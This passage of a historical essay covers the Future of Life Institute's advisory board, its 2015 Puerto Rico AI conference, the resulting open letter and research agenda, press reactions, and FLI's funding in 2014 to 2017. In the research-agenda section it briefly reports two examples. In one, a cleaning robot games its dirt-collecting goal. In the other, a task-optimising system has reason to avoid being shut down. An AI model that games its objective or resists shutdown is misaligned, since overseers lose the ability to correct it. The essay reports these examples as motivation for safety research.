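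Krakovna insisted that the board was "not just for prestige". Besides the local members who came to meetings, some advisers joined projects from a distance. The clearest examples of their work come from 2015:

- Brynjolfsson led an open letter on AI and the economy. He was worried that new technology would increase inequality, and he recruited economists and business leaders to propose policies. Over 1,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Future of Life Institute.
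- Russell worked with FLI on its open letter against autonomous weapons. He also answered questions at one of the dinners that FLI held for researchers and grant winners.
- Hawking explained the aims of the beneficial AI movement at a Google conference and answered questions about AI from Reddit users.
- Bostrom spoke with Tegmark at a United Nations event on AI safety in October. A month earlier, he and Russell had joined a discussion in London which FLI organised with CSER, and which many members of the British parliament attended, as the Future of Life Institute recalled.

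This was useful work, and most of it was public speaking or persuasion. FLI also planned to offer its advisers to journalists for comment, which Open Philanthropy thought might improve the public discussion. A board that met to criticise FLI's plans would have been useful in a different way. The advisers near Boston may have done some of this at the brainstorming meetings, but almost all the examples FLI chose for its reports are of advisers speaking to people outside FLI.

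The board included two actors, Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. When a reader asked Krakovna why Freeman was on a "scientific" advisory board, she answered that he was an experienced science communicator who could advise FLI on outreach. Another reader suggested that FLI simply had one advisory board and named it after the majority of its members. When someone else asked how FLI had recruited the two actors, Krakovna said that both cared about science and the future and that Tegmark already knew them.

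Krakovna's answer is reasonable for an organisation whose main work was outreach, and Alda had spent years presenting a science programme. Calling the board scientific still invited the question, since an actor's support is no evidence that AI is dangerous. In January 2015 The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) reported FLI's first open letter under a joke about being enslaved by machines, and pointed out that Hawking and Musk sat on the scientific board alongside Freeman. CSER's founders had chosen eminent advisers to avoid looking flaky. FLI's advisers brought it more attention, but Freeman's name also made it easier to mock.

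The board had two other weaknesses. Russell is the only computer scientist among the members that Wikipedia names, while four of the advisers whose names are known, Hawking, Wilczek, Perlmutter and Rees, were physicists or astronomers. FLI wanted above all to persuade AI researchers, but most of its famous supporters came from Tegmark's field. The board also had 13 men and one woman in 2017, although two of FLI's five founders were women. Tegmark's habit of recruiting people he already knew may explain both weaknesses, since physics and technology companies were largely male.

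## The Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015

FLI's advisory board had too few AI researchers, so the founders recruited leading figures in AI to help plan their first conference. The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", brought 79 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Within ten days of its end, FLI had published an open letter and a list of research topics, and Elon Musk had promised $10 million for the research.

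### The committee and the guests

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, of whom Tegmark was the only FLI founder. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had written the standard AI textbook together. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft. Francesca Rossi, Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan were professors in AI or robotics, and Erik Brynjolfsson was an MIT economist on FLI's advisory board. Their backing made the invitation harder for AI professors to ignore than one from Tegmark, a cosmologist, alone.

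Most of the committee had been interested in the subject long before FLI existed. Horvitz and Selman had co-chaired a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and Shanahan had just finished a book called *The Technological Singularity*, according to the participant booklet, FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015). Norvig and Horvitz appear neither in the booklet nor among the 79 people named under the group photograph, so they probably helped plan the meeting without attending it.

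Tegmark, Aguirre, Krakovna, Chita-Tegmark and three helpers organised the conference locally. Tallinn paid for it, and CSER gave organisational support (CSER, 2015). The Future of Humanity Institute listed one of its people as an organiser and author of the technical agenda.

Google sent the largest group of any company, including four people from DeepMind, the neural network researcher Ilya Sutskever and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. The two founders of Vicarious, a smaller AI company, also came. The university researchers included Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI; Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the main textbook on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards). Economists, lawyers and philosophers also attended. Howie Lempel came from the Open Philanthropy Project, which later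 added its own money to Musk's donation.

About 20 of the 79 attendees worked for MIRI, FHI or CSER, or helped to run FLI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended, as did Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares of MIRI and Huw Price of CSER. People who had worried about superintelligence for years were a minority in Puerto Rico, whereas the guests at MIRI's workshops had mostly been young people who came to work on MIRI's problems.

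### Secrecy and the programme

FLI invited no journalists and did not announce the conference until it was over. It also applied what it called Chatham House Rules, promising that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without permission. The usual Chatham House Rule is less strict and lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not identify the speaker. Popular Science, in an article reposted in ePanorama's *Stephen Hawking talking technology*, called the event "genuinely secretive". FLI said it wanted "candid and constructive discussions". A Google researcher could speculate about human-level AI, or a sceptic could admit to some worry, without being quoted in the press.

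Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't check what people said on the panels or who disagreed with whom. Most speakers later released their slides, as Galef (2015) announced in *AI Conference* on 11 January. FLI's programme has no slides for Musk. The main public record of his talk is a Wired report, McMillan (2015), *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, which places him on stage that Sunday to discuss an intelligence explosion, in which a self-improving machine quickly and far surpasses human intelligence.

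| Session | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning | Overview of the four themes | Ryan Calo (law), Brynjolfsson (economics), Sutton (human-level AI), Russell (the long term) |
| Saturday afternoon | How to get the economic benefits of AI without harming workers | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Sunday morning | Whether, how and when human-level AI will arrive | Hassabis, Dileep George, Mitchell |
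| Sunday afternoon | "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn, Musk |
| Monday morning | Law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff, David Vladeck |

Each long session had a few 20-minute talks and then a panel. The two main afternoons began with more than two hours of "free play/breakout sessions on the beach", after which the small groups reported back.

The order of subjects probably made agreement easier. The first full session was on jobs and the economy, which guests could discuss without an opinion on superintelligence. On Sunday morning the organisers asked the speakers to discuss only whether and when human-level AI would come, and to leave its goals and ethics for the afternoon. This separated two questions that people often argue about together, so a researcher who thought human-level AI was a century away could say so in the morning and still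 discuss in the afternoon how to make it safe. By the time Bostrom and Musk spoke about an intelligence explosion, the guests had spent a day and a half together.

### The open letter

The organisers had an open letter for the guests to agree on. It was circulated at the conference, according to one researcher's list of activities published by the Future of Humanity Institute. FLI made the letter public on 11 January, according to World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015).

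The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), opens with the progress of the previous 20 years, from speech recognition to self-driving vehicles. It then describes a cycle in which even small improvements in performance are worth a lot of money, so companies invest more in research, which brings further improvements. It says the benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. The signatories therefore recommend more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial" as it grows more capable, meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They call this research important and timely, and say it can start now.

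None of the four paragraphs contains the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence". The closest phrase is "potential pitfalls". The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down, ask governments to do anything or promise to change their own work. Ten years later, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Anyone who signs that statement has to take a position on superintelligence, which the 2015 signatories did not have to do.

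"Do what we want them to do" covers almost any worry about AI. An engineer could sign because a self-driving car might misread a road sign, and Yudkowsky could sign because a superintelligence might pursue the wrong goal and kill everyone. They would disagree about the size of the problem but agree that research on it is a good idea. The signatories also did not need to think human-level AI was close. *The future of artificial intelligence*, published that week by CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that hosted CSER, described human-level AI as "still decades away, or possibly even centuries". Aguirre remembered the same mood in a 2025 conversation with Filan.

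### The research priorities document

The letter was short because the detail was in an attached paper, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Russell (a leading AI professor), Dewey (a superintelligence researcher from FHI) and Tegmark (the president of FLI) wrote the first draft, with major input from two FLI volunteers, János Kramár and Richard Mallah. Dietterich, Hassabis, Horvitz, Rossi, Selman and many others commented on it.

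The document divides research into short-term and long-term work. The short-term part begins with economics and law. Its questions include the order in which jobs will be automated, and who should be liable if self-driving cars halve the roughly 40,000 yearly traffic deaths in the United States but their makers face 20,000 lawsuits. The rest of the short-term part covers computer science under four headings, which the long-term part also uses.

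| Heading | What researchers want to know | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that software meets its specification | Proving things about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Giving a cleaning robot a goal that it can't satisfy in a useless way | Getting a system to learn human values that nobody can fully write down |
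| Security | How to stop deliberate manipulation | Detecting intruders and malicious software | Building "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Handing control between a self-driving car and its driver | Designing systems that do not resist being switched off |

The document's most useful idea for a newcomer is the difference between verification and validity. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm, because the real world may not satisfy φ or ψ may be the wrong requirement. The document's example of the second problem comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will repeatedly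 dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Its designer should have asked for a clean floor. A proof can't reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

A mistake of this kind in a vacuum cleaner is a nuisance. The long-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" applies the same reasoning to systems that act on their own in many areas of life, where a wrong goal could do far more harm. It adds that a system choosing the best actions for its task has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't finish the task if it is off. The short-term and long-term parts use the same headings, which showed researchers in software verification or computer security that they already had relevant skills, whatever they thought of superintelligence.

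The drafters justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. A homeowner pays a modest premium because the chance of a fire is not negligible, and the drafters argued that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks is negligible. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The comparison is a good argument for spending something on the research, but it does not show how much. An insurance policy also pays out after a fire, whereas nobody knew whether safety research done in 2015 would be useful for much later systems. Open Philanthropy, which wanted to fund the research, named this uncertainty as the most significant risk of its grant.

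The document discusses superintelligence separately only at the end, mostly in quotations from earlier projects. The longest is from the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research, so sceptics could find their own view in the document.

In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Soares writes that the document cites MIRI's past work extensively. This is true of the long-term part, which cites at least five of MIRI's technical reports. MIRI had also written a series of overview papers to prepare for the conference. The short-term part relies on work by economists, lawyers and mainstream computer scientists. MIRI's research problems were therefore one part of a much larger list, in a document that the president of AAAI had commented on and endorsed.

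### What the signatures prove

The letter gained support from people who had never appeared publicly alongside MIRI. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, all signed, although none of them is listed as a participant in the meeting. Researchers from IBM and Microsoft and the head of Nvidia also signed. *Making a Difference*, FLI's annual report for 2015, puts the number of signatories at over 8,600 by the end of that year. The number on FLI's website has since reached 11,251.

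Musk cited the signatures as his reason for donating. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him on 15 January as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed with them and was therefore committing $10 million. He was already advising FLI and CSER and had spoken at the conference, so the letter probably did little to convince him of the danger. But it allowed him to present the gift as support for a scientific field, when it might otherwise have looked like a response to his private fear.

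"AI safety" was Musk's phrase, and a fair summary of "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". But many people who heard it from Musk would think of human extinction, an idea that some of the signatories firmly rejected. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015), Bengio complained that talk of extreme danger confused the public and might put off investors and students. He also feared that "crazy people" who believed it might attack researchers. Dileep George of Vicarious, who had spoken in Puerto Rico and commented on the research priorities document, said that researchers had an obligation to teach the public "the difference between Hollywood and reality". Another signatory, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher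 of Doomsday* (2015).

None of these three contradicted himself. A signature shows that someone thought research on robust and beneficial AI was worth expanding and was willing to say so alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It doesn't by itself show that the signer expected superintelligence, feared extinction or planned to work on the problem. The number of signatures is also no guide to opinion in the field, because it includes entrepreneurs, physicists and journalists as well as AI researchers, and people who disagreed did not sign.

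A letter that warned of extinction would have been better evidence of what its signatories believed, but Bengio and George would probably not have signed it, and Etzioni almost certainly would not have. FLI got wide agreement on a weaker claim that was enough to justify a research programme. This became a problem only when people cited the signatures as support for the claim about extinction.

### How the press reported it

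Some journalists did this almost immediately. World Book ran a headline about scientists and technology leaders warning of AI risks. A few days later, The Christian Science Monitor published *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). The article was much calmer than its headline. It explained that FLI did not want to halt AI research, and it quoted Tegmark's reason for choosing the name "Future of Life Institute", which was to emphasise the positive in a way that "Existential Risk Institute" would not.

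Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter and the research document "remarkably even-handed" and accused the BBC of printing a falsehood in its headline. Other reports were accurate. CIO Australia's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* quoted the letter's request and described the questions about law and privacy in the attached document.

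The alarming headlines were wrong about the text, but they had some basis in the opinions of the people behind it. The Monitor quoted a description of FLI as "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", which is what its founders had set it up to do. Hawking and Musk were FLI's most famous advisers, and both had already warned about AI in much stronger terms than the letter used. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) printed part of the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, including its comparison to an alien invasion, just before a section on the "rather modest" open letter, and noted that all four had signed both. A reader who knew the article could reasonably suspect that the letter had been toned down.

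AI researchers would sign only a modest text, while journalists were more interested in Hawking and Musk. The two men's fame brought the letter readers whom a list of computer science problems would never have reached, but it also produced headlines that annoyed researchers. By April 2015, TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* had criticized Musk, Hawking, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak for "poisoning the well" on a subject that, in its view, they did not truly understand.

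### Whether the meeting made the subject mainstream

FLI's annual report says, next to a count of participants, that the conference started "it all". A few pages later, it says the conference "helped launch" a process by which the movement for beneficial AI went mainstream in 2015. The second claim is much easier to defend, because several other causes were at work before the meeting.

Researchers had discussed the long-term effects of AI in an organised way since at least the AAAI panel of 2008–09. In 2014 Horvitz set out plans for Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, whose subjects included loss of control over AI systems. AAAI also had a committee on the impact and ethics of AI. The research priorities document mentions all three as earlier efforts and presents its own work as "a natural continuation" of them.

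Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Soares recalled that a year later Musk, Gates and Sam Altman readily cited it, and The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) credited the book with an "outsize" effect on the discussion. Public warnings also came before the meeting. Hawking and his co-authors published theirs in April 2014, and Musk was in the press on the subject by November. The website Edge.org asks well-known thinkers one question a year, and its question for 2015 was about machines that think. Many of the replies did not help FLI's cause. Scientific American quoted the answer of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who accused people who feared AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

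The progress of AI itself may have been the largest cause. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, its largest European acquisition up to then. The Cambridge article explained the timing of the open letter by rapid improvement in image recognition, speech recognition and robotics, which made effects on society "that seemed far away now suddenly seem pressing". NextDraft's *Ai Yai Yai* highlighted a similar explanation from McMillan's report, that computer vision and speech recognition were "starting to work". Krakovna's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) reported that almost 4,000 people attended the field's main machine learning conference in 2015, nearly twice as many as in 2014. With the field growing this fast, interest in its dangers would probably have grown even if FLI had never existed.

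The dates also cast doubt on one of FLI's own examples. Its annual report lists a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI in early 2015 among the results of the conference, the open letters and the grants. But the 23 January version of the research priorities document already cites a paper from an AAAI workshop on AI and ethics, apparently the same event. Nobody could have organized that workshop and chosen its papers in the eighteen days after the guests left Puerto Rico.

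Some results are much easier to trace to the meeting. The research priorities document came out of it and became the basis for FLI's grants competition that year. Musk spoke there on 4 January and made his pledge on 15 January. Without the meeting he might have given money to AI safety anyway, perhaps to MIRI or CSER, but he seems unlikely to have funded an open competition among university researchers before so many of them had shown an interest. MIRI also made useful contacts. By July it was talking to DeepMind and Vicarious, and Russell and Selman had become its research advisers. The two main machine learning and AI conferences were also planning their first sessions on AI safety. Mallah helped to organise one of them, and Rossi, who was on FLI's organising committee, was president of the other conference.

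### What people said changed their minds

Soares flew to Puerto Rico expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines are a serious risk. He wrote that he instead found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared desire to work on them. He called the meeting the turning point "as far as I can tell", but in the same article he traced much of the progress to earlier conferences, blogs and research by MIRI and others. The article appeared just before a fundraising campaign, and in it he told MIRI's donors that their support had led up to this moment.

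His account describes surprise at other people's opinions. The guests may have changed their minds on the island, or they may have agreed with more of his case all along than he had realised. The second is quite likely for a group that included Legg, Shanahan, Selman and Russell, who had thought about superintelligence for years. The private meeting gave them a chance to hear how many others had done the same. That would be a real effect even if no one changed their mind, because a researcher who knows that the president of AAAI takes a problem seriously may feel able to put a student on it.

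In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work, recalled that he had long wondered why so few people with relevant expertise were concerned about the risks of AI. He had guessed that the experts had good reasons and did not bother to explain them. He gave up this view after getting to know AI researchers better, seeing how people received *Superintelligence* and hearing reports from Puerto Rico, among other things. He came to think that no field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' silence was weak evidence of safety. He was not at the conference, and he did not say how much each of these influenced him.

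Karnofsky's account is probably the most useful because he was publicly giving up a position and had no reason to flatter FLI. It also matters for funding, since his change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. The effect had limits, however. Bengio and George both signed the letter, one of them after attending the conference, but in March both were still dismissing the claims of extreme danger.

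In the middle of 2014, by Soares's count, fewer than five people worked full-time on what he called AI alignment. A year later, FLI was paying 37 teams. Comparing the subject before and after January 2015 can rule out the meeting as the cause of some developments, such as the AAAI workshop, which came too early. But it can't separate the conference's effects from those of the book published six months earlier or the success of deep learning, because all three affected the same people in the same months. Separating them would have required putting the same questions to the guests and to similar researchers who stayed home, both before the conference and a year later.

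## Who paid for the institute and how the money moved, 2014–2017

FLI had about $179,000 when the guests arrived in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2015. Two weeks later Elon Musk promised it more than fifty times as much. Over the next three years most of FLI's money came from Musk and Open Philanthropy, nearly all of it for researchers at other institutions. Tallinn and a few other donors paid for most of FLI's own work.

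### Tallinn, Wage and the first year

Tallinn and Matt Wage, a financial trader who gave much of his pay to charity, provided the seed money. FLI took in $201,329 and spent $22,410 in 2014, the first year for which ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer has figures from its public tax returns (Form 990). Volunteers and unpaid directors did the work, so the public launch, the Harvard lectures and months of preparation for Puerto Rico cost very little.

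Tallinn alone paid for the Puerto Rico conference. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Making a Difference Annual Report* does not give the conference's cost, but it attributes 5% of that year's $2.9 million in spending, about $145,000, to conferences, mainly Puerto Rico. FLI started 2015 with slightly more than that, and the conference began on 2 January, so Tallinn's gift probably arrived in 2014 and made up most of FLI's revenue that year.

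The report also thanks Wage, Nisan Stiennon, Jacob Trefethen and the writer Sam Harris for helping with everything else FLI had done so far. It names seven donors in all, including Musk and Open Philanthropy, but lists 103 donations in 2015 and only four donors who gave $5,000 or more. Some of the seven may have given less than $5,000, or given it in 2014. FLI may also have left Musk out of the count because his money was in a separate fund.

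### The terms of Musk's gift

FLI announced, in a notice that Siegel reposted, that Musk had "decided to donate" $10 million. A week later, Galef (2015) used the same words in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* and also called the gift a pledge. A pledge is a promise to pay, so neither notice is evidence that FLI had received any money.

The gift was also restricted to uses agreed with the donor. It was for research, so FLI could not spend it on a news site or a campaign against nuclear weapons. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI could use no more than $6 million of the $10 million for its first grants competition, and had to spread that $6 million over three years at $2 million a year.

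Spreading the $6 million evenly over three years caused a problem, because researchers could apply for one, two or three years of funding and mostly wanted the same amount each year. If FLI had promised $1.7 million a year to three-year projects and $300,000 to a one-year project, it would have used the full $2 million in the first year. But all the projects started at about the same time, so $300,000 would have gone unspent in each of the next two years. FLI could spend the full $6 million only if it turned down every short project, however good.

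FLI kept its grant money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The charity legally owns the money paid in, and the donor, or someone the donor chooses, advises it on where to send the money. According to Fortune (2022), these funds appeal to wealthy givers because they can deduct the gift from their taxable income at once, with no obligation or deadline to pass the money on. In its annual report for 2015, FLI thanked the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing "the donor advised fund that has enabled our grantmaking".

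Such a fund suited an organisation with almost no administration, because the winning teams were in six countries and all had to be paid. It also made the money much harder to trace.

### Open Philanthropy's two grants

Open Philanthropy wanted the competition to succeed because it was the first to offer money explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy followed the applications as they came in and decided that $6 million would not cover all the good ones. In May 2015 it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After its staff attended the final panel meeting in late June, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. Good Ventures, the foundation that provided the money, dates the award to August.

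Open Philanthropy considered whether giving too early would only replace money that Musk would have added anyway, and concluded that his share was unlikely to rise. Its grant therefore probably paid for projects that FLI would otherwise have rejected, though Open Philanthropy thought some of them could have found money elsewhere. The grant also helped with the timing problem because it did not have to last three years. Open Philanthropy looked for short projects that could take their money over a longer period, and many of the applicants it approached agreed.

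The relationship was awkward at times because FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also helping it judge the applications that the money would support. Before the second round, FLI polled reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-round proposals were high quality. Open Philanthropy then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. It did not accuse FLI of misleading it, but blamed the tension between FLI's roles, since FLI was expected to point out weak applications as a partner but had a reason not to as a fundraiser. Open Philanthropy still called these problems minor and said it was very happy with the outcome.

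In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FLI another $100,000 for general support, which FLI could spend as it liked. FLI's plans for the year came to at least $420,000:

| Planned activity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Two-person news and communications staff | $150,000 |
| Campaign against investment in nuclear weapons | $100,000 |
| Second AI safety conference | At least $150,000 |
| Travel to AI conferences | $20,000 |

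Half of the nuclear budget was for financial research to identify the companies involved, and $45,000 was for part-time student organisers at universities.

Open Philanthropy had the most doubts about this campaign. FLI hoped to persuade universities and cities to sell their shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. As Open Philanthropy understood the plan, these sales would increase the stigma attached to the weapons, which would push governments towards having fewer of them. It guessed that success in such a campaign was only weakly linked to attitudes to nuclear policy. It also worried that if the campaign did well, FLI might struggle to recruit staff for a larger one. But it thought the subject needed new voices, and it expected to learn whether FLI could do good work outside AI.

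FLI spent less on its nuclear campaign than it had planned. Its *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report* puts 2016 spending at $2.6 million, of which at most 2% (about $52,000) went to nuclear projects. Outreach took 7% (about $180,000) and conferences 6% (about $156,000), both close to the plan.

Open Philanthropy thought FLI could probably have raised most or all of the money from other donors with similar values, many of them effective altruists. Open Philanthropy kept giving after 2016, and its support for FLI totals $1.9 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on FLI.

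### What the tax returns show

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Left at year end | Spending in FLI's annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 | – |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 | $2.9 million |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 | $2 million |
| Total | $7,905,809 | $6,392,387 | | |

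The two sets of spending figures agree to within about $100,000 for 2016 and 2017 but differ by about $1.2 million for 2015. Revenue over the four years totaled about $7.9 million, less than Musk's pledge alone.

Timing seems unlikely to explain the 2015 gap. If FLI had counted grants in its annual report for 2015 that it did not pay until 2016, its tax return for 2016 would show about $1.2 million more spending than its annual report for that year, but the difference is only about $100,000. Timing could still be the explanation if FLI counted the same grants in both annual reports, but nothing else suggests that it did.

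A better explanation is that the donor-advised fund paid grant recipients directly. If the Silicon Valley Community Foundation sent money straight to a university, FLI could fairly list the grant among its achievements, but the money would not pass through FLI's accounts or appear on its tax return. FLI's list of the 2015 awards fits this explanation. It is headed "Recommended for Funding" and gives the sums under "Amount Recommended", the wording an adviser to such a fund would use.

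However, the fund cannot have paid all of that year's grants directly. By FLI's percentages, about $320,000 of its 2015 spending went to things other than research grants. The tax return shows $1.7 million of spending, so about $1.4 million of grants must have gone through FLI's accounts. The remaining $1.2 million or so would not have passed through them. This is an inference from the totals, and neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy describes the payments in this much detail.

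The gap is almost exactly the size of Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 grant, which may have gone into the donor-advised fund and on to the universities without passing through FLI's accounts. However, Good Ventures names FLI as the recipient, and FLI rounded its $2.9 million, so the gap could be anywhere from about $1.15 million to $1.25 million. The schedule of grants attached to the full 2015 return should settle the question, since a nonprofit lists there the larger grants that it paid to US organisations itself.

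FLI's revenue over the four years fell short of Musk's $10 million pledge, but under the terms of the first competition only $6 million of the pledge was due by the end of 2017. Open Philanthropy's two grants bring the total to about $7.3 million. If all of that had passed through FLI's accounts, everyone else would have given only about $600,000. But FLI spent about $1.5 million on things other than research grants, and the big grants were meant for research. Either some of the grant money never passed through FLI's accounts, as the 2015 figures suggest, or Musk had paid less than $6 million by the end of 2017.

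### How much of the $10 million Musk paid

FLI's annual reports give a rough lower figure. They put research at 89% of spending in 2015, 84% in 2016 and 61% in 2017, or about $6 million in total. FLI's *2017 Making a Difference Annual Report* explains that most grant payments that year were second instalments for three-year projects, so more was still to come. If the researchers had by then used all of Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000, the remaining $4.8 million or so probably came from Musk, assuming that other donors did not pay for much of the research. FLI thanked Musk in all three reports, and in those for 2016 and 2017 it credited his donation with allowing the grants programme to continue.

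The other $4 million of the pledge is harder to trace. Chronicle of Philanthropy lists Musk as having given FLI $10 million in 2015, but it may have taken the figure from the announcement. The Musk Foundation, his private charity, cannot have paid the full sum that year. Quartz reviewed its tax filings and found that it gave away an average of $493,801 a year between 2002 and 2015, or about $7 million in total for all causes, and had only $57,000 left in 2015. Musk could still have paid the $10 million himself by putting it in the donor-advised fund that year and letting FLI draw on it slowly. In that case he would have kept his promise in full in 2015, and FLI's low revenue would not be evidence otherwise.

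Five payments of $2 million, ending in 2019, would also fit the later figures. They would add up to $10 million and explain why FLI's revenue, which stayed between $2.1 million and $3.3 million every year from 2015 to 2019, dropped to $482,479 in 2020. FLI had a use for more grant money after the first three years, since it opened a second AI safety competition in December 2017.

Alexander (2022) reports in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* that the Musk Foundation also sent FLI $4 million in 2021. Added to the $6 million for the first competition, this would also make $10 million. Alexander does not connect the payment with the pledge, and it may have been a new gift six years later. Round sums like these can easily add up to $10 million by chance, so neither match is strong evidence.

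FLI's tax returns are unlikely to show which of these explanations is right, because the public copy of a charity's return can leave out its donors' names. The returns of Musk's foundation are not much more help. A private foundation must list the organisations it pays, which is how the $4 million came to light, but Quartz found that most of the foundation's large grants after 2015 went to financial institutions that had begun to manage Musk's giving. When such an institution pays a charity, its own return lists the payment but not whose account it came from.

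When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in 2026, he testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million "in strict monetary terms" (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). He also acknowledged that no contract had set terms for those donations (Bloomberg, *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI*, 2026). This testimony cannot show what he paid FLI, but it does make the conditions on the FLI money look unusually strict for Musk. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page now describes his gift as "seed funding" for the grants programme and does not give an amount.

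At least $4.8 million of the pledge had probably reached researchers by the end of 2017, and Musk may have paid the full $6 million due by then. He may well have paid all $10 million eventually, but these figures don't prove it.

### Dependence on a few donors

If Musk paid his three instalments on time, he and Open Philanthropy provided between 80% and 92% of the money FLI handled from 2014 to 2017. The lower figure assumes that $1.2 million bypassed FLI's accounts in 2015, and the higher one that all the money passed through them. The number of donations grew from 103 in 2015 to 143 in 2016 and 160 in 2017, but in each of the last two years only eight donors gave $5,000 or more. Four gave at least $100,000 in 2017. In its 2017 annual report, FLI thanked eight donors by name, probably the eight who gave $5,000 or more that year. They included Musk, Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, Wage and the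 Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research groups in the field.

These totals make FLI look richer than it was. Its spending outside research grants rose from about $320,000 in 2015 to about $780,000 in 2017, and Musk's restricted gift could not pay for most of it. FLI had $1.5 million left at the end of 2017, but it probably still owed about $1.1 million of that to the 37 research teams, since it had awarded $7.1 million in 2015 and paid out about $6 million on research. That would leave roughly $400,000, or about six months of its other costs. Losing Tallinn's or Wage's support could therefore have hurt the website and the conferences more than losing Musk's.

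Several of FLI's donors also funded its sister organisations. Tallinn, already a donor to MIRI, was also a prominent donor to FHI, and Musk funded FHI too, according to Fortune (2020). Open Philanthropy expected that anyone who replaced its $100,000 would probably share its priorities. FLI had reached researchers whom MIRI and FHI had not, but apart from Musk, it had much less success finding donors outside the same circle.

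The evidence is mixed on whether donors determined FLI's individual decisions. Musk's terms affected how long a project FLI could afford to fund, but a panel of reviewers recommended the winners. Tallinn was both a donor and one of the five directors, which gave him a say that no other donor had. FLI now says that he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four directors, and that no other donor influences its positions. Despite Open Philanthropy's doubts, FLI was still campaigning on nuclear weapons in 2017, when it supported the United Nations negotiations on a ban.

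The money had a clearer effect on FLI's choice of subject. Despite FLI's broad mission, most of its spending in 2015 went to AI research grants, because Musk had offered to pay for them. At the end of that year Tegmark wrote that FLI hoped to develop a similar programme for biotechnology, but none appears in the spending figures for 2016 or 2017. FLI may have lacked the contacts in biology to run one, but it also had no donor offering millions of dollars for it.

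By 2020 FLI's revenue had fallen to less than a quarter of its 2015 level. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, values at $665.8 million. That is more than eighty times the total revenue on FLI's tax returns for 2014 to 2017.

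## The 2015 grants competition

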